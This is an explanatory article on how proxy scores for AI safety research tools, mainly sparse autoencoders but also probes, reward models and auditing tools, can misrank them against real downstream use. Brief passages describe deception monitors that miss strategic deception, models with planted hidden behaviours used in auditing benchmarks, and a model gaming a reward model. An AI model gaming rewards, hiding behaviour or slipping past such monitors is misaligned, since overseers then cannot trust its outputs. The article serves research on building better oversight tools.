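# Proxy metrics for AI safety research tools and how well they predict safety use

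## Research tools, their proxy scores and what misranking means

An intermediate research tool in AI safety is software, often itself a neural network, that researchers build to inspect, monitor, test or train a language model. Such a tool is valuable only for the job it does, which is called its downstream use. For example, a detector of harmful requests is used to catch those requests, and a program that turns a model's internal numbers into sentences is used to help an investigator learn about the model.

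Researchers usually compare two versions of a tool on a proxy score, an easier measurement that stands in for testing both in downstream use, and keep the version that scores better. Sometimes tool A scores higher although tool B does better in downstream use. The score then misranks the tools, and a researcher who trusts it keeps the worse one.

The main safety research tools have different purposes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They are meant to help researchers discover which concepts the model represents. Linear probes are simple classifiers that work on the same internal state and are meant to flag a property such as deception or a harmful request. Auditing tools are meant to help a human or AI investigator find behaviour that a model hides. Natural language autoencoders are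 meant to describe a model's internal state in readable sentences. Reward models score answers, and these scores are meant to guide the training of another model or the choice of its best answer. Model judges are language models that grade the output of other models and are meant to reach the same verdicts as careful people.

Several of these tools look inside the model, and the need for that is growing. The AI company Anthropic's newer Claude models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, according to its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more.

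### Why researchers tune on proxies

The real test is often impractical to run at every design step. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 language models, each with a hidden behaviour that the researchers planted. An investigator agent, an AI agent that uses tools to question a target model, examines every model 16 times and writes 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time before it names its suspicions. Testing one configuration of one tool therefore takes 896 investigations, and a designer comparing ten filter settings would need almost nine thousand. For tuning, Sheshadri and colleagues instead used 12 of the models and a static evaluation, which checks whether a tool's output contains useful evidence about the hidden behaviour, without running an investigation. Human investigators are scarcer still, and they cannot repeat the test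 on a model once they have learned its hidden behaviour.

The best test of a reward model is to train a language model against it and see how good that model becomes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this the gold standard in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, but rule it out as a routine test because of its cost.

The "true features" of a language model are unknown, as Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, so nobody can check an SAE's learned dictionary against them directly. Researchers instead publish small improvements on proxy scores, and the next group builds on whichever variant scored best. The gains accumulate if the scores rank SAEs reliably, but otherwise people spend their effort on changes that only look better and overlook real improvements.

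The models that safety researchers worry about most do not exist yet. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore think researchers can rarely study the real goal directly (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). They recommend proxy tasks, such as extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Such a task is much closer to downstream use than reconstruction error is, but it is still a stand-in. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the task but fail at the real goal. A downstream test can therefore reveal a misranking without showing which tool would work best on next year's models.

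### Activations, linear probes and AUROC

As a language model processes text, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at every layer for every token. These activations encode much of what the model has inferred about the text, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people can't interpret them in raw form.

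The simplest instrument for reading them is the linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a labelled property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted one at every layer of a network to measure how well a straight cut separates the classes there. Their probes left the network itself unchanged. For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) computes

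$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{T}x_j$$

where training sets the weights $w$. Each token contributes a weighted sum of the entries in its activation vector, and the probe averages these over the text. A result above some threshold raises the alarm. The attention probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also learn how much each token position should count.

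A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases a detector catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.89.

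AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one, so two probes with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose probes P and Q both have an AUROC of 0.90. P scores 90 per cent of harmful requests above every harmless one and the other 10 per cent below them all, so it can catch 90 per cent of harmful requests with no false alarms. Q scores every harmful request above 90 per cent of the harmless ones and below the other 10 per cent. Given a million harmless requests, any threshold low enough for Q to catch a harmful request would also flag at least 100,000 harmless ones.

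A tool's score also depends on where the test cases come from. Researchers commonly test a probe on examples held out from its training data, and it may do well there because it has picked up quirks of that source, such as the phrasing of one set of prompts. An out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source than the tool's training or tuning data, is harder and usually more like deployment.

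A high AUROC for a probe on an SAE's output doesn't show that the SAE helped, because the property may be just as easy to detect from the raw activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which monitors how AI agents decide to call software tools, therefore includes a probe on raw activations as a baseline. The raw probe beat the SAE version on every predictive measure reported, for both language models in the comparison. The paper still uses the SAE, arguing that people in fields such as finance need a monitoring signal they can inspect and audit.

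### Rank correlation and the cost of a wrong pick

Rank correlation measures how far two orderings of the same tools agree. It runs from −1, when one ordering reverses the other, to 1, when they are identical. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of tools that both orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho uses the difference $d$ between each tool's ranks in the two orderings. With $n$ tools and no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$.

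Suppose four tools rank A, B, C, D from best to worst by proxy score, and B, A, D, C by downstream use. Of the six pairs, two are reversed (A and B, C and D) and four keep the same order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Each tool's rank differs by one place, so rho is 0.6. A researcher who follows the proxy picks A, which is second-best in downstream use.

Neither coefficient shows how good that pick is, as other possible results for the same proxy order make plain:

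| Order in downstream use | Pairs in disagreement | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | True place of the proxy's favourite, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, D, C | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.6 | second |
| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0.2 | best |
| B, C, D, A | 3 of 6 | 0 | −0.2 | worst |

When tau is zero, the proxy's top choice could be the best tool or the worst. Someone who needs one tool should therefore check how the top-ranked tools performed in actual use, and how large the gaps between tools were, since rank correlation ignores the size of gaps. With few tools, a positive tau can also easily arise by chance. Four tools have 24 possible orderings, and nine of them give a tau of 0.33 or more against any fixed order, so a proxy unrelated to the use would do at least that well more than a third of the time.

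A tool's ranking also depends on what the tool is used for. *RewardBench 2* (2025) considers reward models both for choosing among finished answers and for training a new model, and the same reward model may not be the best at both.

### Five ways for a score and a use to come apart

1. Noise in the score. The same tool gets a different number when the researcher changes the random seed or the sample of test cases, and two tools that lie closer together than this scatter can come out in either order.
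2. Measuring the wrong thing. A score can be perfectly repeatable and yet respond to some property that the downstream use does not need.
3. A change of data. The score comes from one kind of text or one model and the use involves another, where a different tool does better.
4. Optimisation pressure on the score. Researchers or training algorithms push the number up and, sooner or later, find ways of raising it that do nothing for the use.
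5. A user who cannot exploit what the tool offers. The evidence is there in the output, but the investigator never calls the tool, chases a false lead, or fails to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.

Optimisation pressure and changes in the environment can both weaken a proxy that used to work. This weakening over time is called drift, and it means a validation from last year may no longer hold.

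Chanin lists five properties of a good proxy for SAE quality. The score should rise with true quality where that is known, rise during training, give the same number when repeated, separate tools by more than its own noise, and rank them in the same order when someone changes a setting that shouldn't matter. These sensible requirements mostly guard against noise and measuring the wrong thing. A score could meet all five and still fail to predict what an investigator achieves with the tool.

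### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation itself destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal $G$ but sees only a metric $M$, and admits only states of the world where $M$ reaches some threshold. For a tool builder, the states are candidate versions of the tool, $G$ is performance in use and $M$ is the proxy score. The paper describes four variants of the effect.

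Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. If $M$ equals $G$ plus a random error, the candidates with the highest $M$ tend to have high quality and also lucky errors. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected quality at a score $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = m \cdot \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

so with equal variances half of a winner's apparent lead is luck. The top scorer is still the best bet in this model. Its margin is exaggerated, and no choice of metric short of an exact one removes the effect.

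In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between score and goal holds over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes that selection reaches. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, so the relationship between measured wind and damage changes where the damage is worst. A simplified rule fitted to ordinary cases can fail in the same way.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention weakens the link between a proxy and what it is meant to predict. For example, drilling students in general test-taking skill raises their marks on two tests but makes each mark a weaker predictor of the other. If the teacher alters the marks directly, they no longer measure learning.

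Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras. A language model that learns to get high reward-model scores with bad answers is in a similar position to the breeders.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post on Garrabrant's earlier version of this scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair as a point about the law's history, but the regressional effect is hard to leave out when choosing between tools, since anyone who tries fifty settings and reports the best score encounters it.

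How much harm optimisation pressure does depends on the errors in the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal. Intuitively, a tool is unlikely to reach an extreme score without real quality when huge errors are very rare, but when they are less rare, the top-ranked tools are mostly those with large errors in their favour. Nanda and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a lie detector that catches only models that explicitly say they are lying. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such statements and fail against strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking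 how the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to test on other distributions.

### Imperfect proxy, misranking proxy, useless tool

Arguments about these tools often conflate the claims that a proxy is imperfect, that it misranks tools, and that a tool is useless. A proxy is imperfect if its scores don't exactly match performance in use. This is true of nearly every measurement, and it doesn't harm a choice between tools as long as the proxy ranks them in the right order. A proxy misranks tools if it orders them differently from their performance in use, and showing this requires both measurements for at least two tools. The third claim is about the tool rather than the proxy, and testing it requires comparing the tool with a simple baseline on the job itself.

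None of these follows from another. For example, a proxy could rank ten SAEs in the right order even if a plain linear probe beat all ten at the task, or in the wrong order even if all ten beat the probe.

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, guided by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. They later complained that they could not tell what a lower but non-zero error meant for anything an SAE might do. They were objecting that the score was hard to interpret, which does not by itself show that it ranked any two SAEs in the wrong order. Their doubts about SAEs came from disappointing results on concrete tasks. They cut back their SAE research but did not call the technique useless. They still rate it as a powerful way to discover things in a model that nobody had thought to look for, and judge only that it did not justify the amount of work the field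 was putting into it.

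## Sparse autoencoders scored by reconstruction and sparsity

The DeepMind group's SAE work in 2024 was guided by the trade-off between how closely an SAE can rebuild a model's activations and how few dictionary directions it uses to do so. Researchers can easily compute both measures from the SAE, the language model and ordinary text, without labels or human judgement. These measures became the main basis for comparing new designs.

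Language models seem to represent many concepts as directions in activation space. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", where the activation might be a sum of the directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Only a few concepts are relevant to any one token, so a good SAE should be able to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a very large dictionary.

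### From activation to latents and back

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. In the basic version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set out in their benchmark paper *SAEBench*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $h$, one for each latent:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

Each latent's value is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus a constant, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. A latent with a positive value is active, or "fires", and the others are silent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

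$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each column of $W_D$ is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies every direction by its latent's value and adds up the results, so silent latents contribute nothing. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm), and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of active latents, small. But a count changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training, which is why the loss uses L1 instead.

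That substitution makthe SAE underestimate latent values, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose one latent should have the value 1 and $\lambda$ is 1. The loss at value $h$ is $(1-h)^2 + h$, which is lowest at 0.5, so the trained SAE underestimates the latent by half. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) addresses shrinkage with an encoder that computes which latents are active separately from how strongly they fire. This Gated SAE applies the penalty only to the first calculation.

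Other designs drop the L1 penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. BatchTopK applies this limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

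### The frontier and the loss-recovered score

To compare designs, researchers train several SAEs of each design at different sparsity settings and plot reconstruction quality against L0. The resulting curve is the design's frontier. One design beats another if it reconstructs better at every L0.

The Gated SAE was a large advance by this standard. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that it needed about half as many active latents as the standard design for comparable reconstruction, in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also ran a small double-blind study with expert raters, which did not settle which design's latents were more interpretable. The study may have been too small to detect a difference, but any gain in interpretability was less obvious than the improvement in the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

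Squared error alone doesn't show whether the SAE has lost anything the language model needs. Researchers therefore splice the reconstruction into the model in place of the real activation and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. They usually report the result as loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the unmodified model's prediction loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. An SAE scores 100 per cent if its reconstruction is perfect and 0 per cent if it always outputs zeros.

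Loss recovered makes SAEs look better than they are because it compares them with zeroing the activation, which severely damages the model. Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.3 with the SAE and 12 with the activation zeroed. Loss recovered is then (12 − 3.3)/(12 − 3.0), or 97 per cent, even though a rise of 0.3 in the loss (measured with natural logarithms) means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token has fallen by about a quarter. An SAE that raised the loss twice as much, to 3.6, would still score 93 per cent.

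In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a more natural measure, the amount of pretraining compute needed to train a model with the same loss as the spliced one. They had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2 per cent, but splicing it in raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute.

The compute measure describes the damage more accurately, but it still measures reconstruction, so an SAE could score perfectly on it and be useless. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent at a time. With an entry for every possible activation, it would reconstruct everything at an L0 of 1 but reveal no structure. They wrote that the goal was features useful for applications, and they added tests of whether the latents matched known concepts and had simple explanations.

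### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also favour the worse of two realistic dictionaries. Suppose "snake" makes up 5 per cent of the words starting with S in some text. In one SAE, one latent fires on every S word and a second fires only on "snake". Counting only these two latents, L0 on S words is 1.05. In another SAE, the S latent fires on every S word except "snake", and the snake latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction. Exactly one of the two latents fires on each S word, so L0 is 1.00. Both SAEs produce the same decoder output, so their reconstruction is equally good, but a detector built on the second SAE's S latent misses 5 per cent of S words.

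The L1 penalty is also lower for the second SAE. If the two concept directions are perpendicular and every dictionary direction has length 1, the first SAE needs two latents at value 1 to reconstruct "snake", for a total of 2. The second needs only one latent, at about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second SAE, whose dictionary has the hole.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" and found it in real SAEs. Their main example comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its small Gemma 2 models. Latent 6510 of one SAE looks like a detector for words starting with S, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. The direction of latent 1085 has about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as that of latent 6510, but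 latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount.

To check that the model relied on this component, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short". Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they first subtracted the "starts with S" part from its direction, zeroing the latent had little effect. They also reproduced absorption with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. The paper includes a proof that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

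Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was worse in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it excludes cases where the main latent fired weakly or several other latents absorbed the feature together.

Absorption is a problem for safety work because it is easy to overlook. People usually interpret a latent by reading the text on which it fires most strongly. That text never includes the examples the latent misses, so a latent for deception could look flawless and still fail to fire on some particular kind of deception.

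*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes two related distortions. In feature splitting, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a general latent such as "punctuation mark". In feature composition, the SAE learns one latent for "red triangle" where the model has separate concepts of red and triangle. Both lower the number of active latents without hurting reconstruction.

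### The cost of a wrong L0

Comparing SAEs on a frontier plot treats L0 as a free choice, with no correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

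They then built an SAE with the correct dictionary and allowed it only five active latents. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong dictionary. The correct dictionary did worse because five latents that each represent a single feature must leave out most of the active features. A latent that also contains bits of other features that tend to occur alongside its own will, on average, recover some of what is missing. So a frontier plot would lead researchers to reject a training method that produced perfect dictionaries at any L0 below the true one.

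In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. They prove that when an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Latents also pick up negative components of features that rarely occur with the ones they represent. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

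Reconstruction still led to the true features when the L0 was right, but nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, two small open models, performance on more than 100 concept-detection tasks peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

They propose another proxy score that needs no labels, the average similarity between pairs of dictionary directions, which should be low when latents are not mixing the same features. On the artificial data, this score reached its minimum at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and its link with detection performance weakened at high L0. They recommend the score mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside tests on labelled tasks where those exist.

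### Matryoshka training

A narrow dictionary causes a similar kind of mixing. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that when an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own, it lowers reconstruction error by blending parts of the leftover features into the latents it has. They call this hedging. It pulls in the opposite direction from absorption, which leaves no safe choice of width:

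| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A general latent is silent where a more specific one fires | A latent includes part of a feature that has no latent of its own |
| Term of the loss that causes it | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| Where it is worse | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |
| Relation between features that it needs | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |

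The Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, is an attempt to keep general concepts intact in a wide dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents in five nested groups: the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all of them. Each group must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it, and the training loss adds up the five errors:

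$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of five sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The last term is a standard addition to reduce the number of latents that permanently stop activating.

In the "snake" example, a general S latent would be in the smallest group and the snake latent in a later one. If the S latent did not activate on "snake", fewer latents would be active, but the smallest group would have no latent to represent the word's first letter, so its reconstruction error would rise.

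At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations than an ordinary BatchTopK SAE (70 per cent against 72 per cent). Its absorption rate on first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE spread the same information over three. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50 per cent longer to train.

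Chanin and colleagues found that hedging is worse in the inner groups because they are in effect very narrow SAEs. Changing the weight on each group's error gives a better balance but removes neither problem.

### SAEBench's eight metrics

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare SAE designs on more than the reconstruction-sparsity frontier. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs: the basic ReLU version, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, and p-annealing, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data cannot explain differences in score. The activations came from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of the much smaller Pythia-160M.

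| Metric | Procedure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Splice the reconstruction into the model | Next-token prediction suffers little |
| Automated interpretability | One language model describes a latent from examples, and a judge uses the description to predict which new texts activate it | The predictions are accurate |
| Sparse probing | Pick the latent (or the few latents) most related to a labelled concept and train a linear probe on it | The probe detects the concept |
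| Feature absorption | Measure how much of a word's first-letter signal comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter | Little comes from elsewhere |
| RAVEL | Transfer selected latent values from one entity to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris | The model places Paris in Japan but still thinks people there speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zero the latents for an unwanted cue that a classifier has learned | The classifier relies on the intended cue |
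| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero the latents for one class and retest the probes for all classes | Only that class's probe gets worse |
| Unlearning | Force latents linked to hazardous biology to negative values whenever they fire | The model fails biology questions but keeps its other knowledge |

The SCR test is easiest to follow through one of its datasets, a set of short biographies. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so it learns gender as well as profession. They find the latents most tied to gender, set typically 20 of them to zero, and test the classifier on data with all four combinations. The score is

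$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after the change, the classifier before it, and a classifier trained on the intended label from the start. If these were 80, 70 and 95 per cent, the SCR score would be 0.4. The test works only if a few latents hold the gender information and don't also hold the profession.

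TPP extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias. Its score is the drop in accuracy of the targeted class's probe minus the average drop for the other classes' probes. RAVEL, SCR and TPP all measure disentanglement, which is how well the SAE puts different concepts in different latents.

### Where the frontier misorders designs

At an L0 below 100, the seven designs rank on the reconstruction-sparsity frontier, from best to worst, as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Someone choosing by this score would take BatchTopK. But Matryoshka was best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200. It led by 30 to 40 per cent on SCR and absorption. Above an L0 of 200, it often lost its lead.

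As with Matryoshka SAEs, the ranking of Gated SAEs depended on the metric. They beat p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but did worse on absorption. ReLU SAEs came last on the reconstruction-sparsity frontier and also trailed every other design on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, although wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at sparse probing with a single latent. The frontier could therefore be used to identify an outdated design, but it was a poor guide to which newer design was best. Karvonen and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

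A test on artificial data supports them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, with correlations and hierarchies meant to resemble those in language. Matryoshka SAEs again matched the true features best and reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time by how well each fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly.

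Chanin and Garriga-Alonso controlled the data, so they could look for the cause by squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the directions overlap more. The Matching Pursuit SAEs then reconstructed better but matched the true features less well, because they were exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. Real models may differ from this data in ways nobody has thought to include. The two results also aren't fully independent, since Chanin co-wrote both benchmarks. Karvonen and Nanda co-wrote both *SAEBench* and the Matryoshka paper.

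The size of the language model matters too. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means a ranking of SAE designs on one model may not carry over to another.

### Wider dictionaries and the choice of L0

The proxies are also misleading guides to how wide a dictionary should be. When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. In Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, reconstruction also improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP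 got worse.

SCR still fell with width for most of the designs without nested groups when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of zeroed latents from 5 to 500. They checked this because any fixed number of latents is a smaller share of a wider dictionary, which could by itself lower the score. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption cause the decline. Limited training may also contribute, since they trained every SAE on the same amount of text and the widest dictionaries had the least data per latent.

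No single L0 suited every task, so a researcher who fixes L0 before deciding what the SAE is for may choose the wrong value. Lower values tended to help human interpretability, while higher ones improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP, and reduced absorption. Sparse probing and SCR sometimes did best in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, although RAVEL and TPP scores were better above 400, far outside the range most researchers use. For the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues had found the cleanest results at 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones.

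### Real uses and further proxies

Most of SAEBench's alternatives to the reconstruction-sparsity frontier are themselves proxy scores. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic and regard most of the other tasks as practically relevant. Few of the tasks are downstream uses in the stricter sense of jobs that somebody wants done.

Unlearning tests a practical use, since developers do want to remove hazardous knowledge from models. SCR comes close to testing one. It automates a method in which a person removes a classifier's bias by inspecting latents, but it replaces the person with a probe trained on gender labels, and someone with a real biased classifier might not have those labels. RAVEL and TPP test whether an intervention changes only its target, but nobody needs the edits themselves, such as making a model say that Paris is in Japan. Automated interpretability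 is a proxy for human understanding, and loss recovered is the original proxy, which measures reconstruction.

This limits what the benchmark can show about misranking. Much of the disagreement it reveals is between proxies. The best evidence that the frontier misranks SAEs for a use is SCR, where Matryoshka had a large lead. Unlearning, the most realistic test, adds little because Matryoshka was not the clear winner, the old ReLU design did about as well as the others, and Gemma-2-2B scored high enough to be worth testing on only one of the available question sets. None of the eight metrics involves catching harmful requests or finding a model's hidden behaviour.

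Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. The metrics themselves may be unreliable. Chanin has audited them, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with parts frozen at random values came close to fully trained ones on reconstruction and interpretability.

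## Testing sparse autoencoder benchmarks against known features and random baselines

Chanin's audit, published in May 2026, tested how reliably six of SAEBench's metrics rank SAEs: SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version of sparse probing, added after SAEBench's publication, uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each probe more carefully. The audit left out absorption, which measures a single fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

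### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin first ran every metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores was noise.

Some metrics were far noisier than others. The standard deviation was 0.2 per cent of the mean for the newer sparse probing metric with five latents and 4.4 per cent for SCR with ten latents zeroed. For TPP, it was 23 per cent with 50 latents and 39 per cent with ten.

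Chanin worked out how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is reliable at the 95 per cent level:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs. The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores, and the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. The threshold is 0.008 for the newer sparse probing. For TPP with 50 latents it is 0.083, while the SAE's average score was only 0.094, so a rival would have to score almost twice as high before a single run could show that it was better.

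TPP with 50 latents was steadier on SAEs for two other language models, at 7 per cent for GPT-2 small and 6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can also reduce this kind of noise by averaging more runs, but averaging doesn't help if a score moves in the wrong direction.

### Scores during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored snapshots of each during training. Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score all improved with training. SCR and TPP scores fell for all four SAEs when the test zeroed 50 or more latents, which, taken at face value, would mean that training makes an SAE worse. With ten latents, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

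That might be partly true for SCR. Absorption lowers the training loss, so longer training could produce more of it, and an SAE with more absorption is worse at representing a concept with a few latents. This could explain why SCR with ten latents fell for BatchTopK but not for Matryoshka, which resists absorption. But the audit did not track absorption, and absorption doesn't easily explain why Matryoshka's scores declined at higher numbers of latents.

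Designers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four, so Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested group sizes were sampled at each training step, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed clear differences between the variants: three reconstruction measures, the share of latents in use, RAVEL's overall score, and the newer sparse probing with one or five latents. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents, the best variant was different for each seed. If the best variant were random, this would happen 38 per cent of the time.

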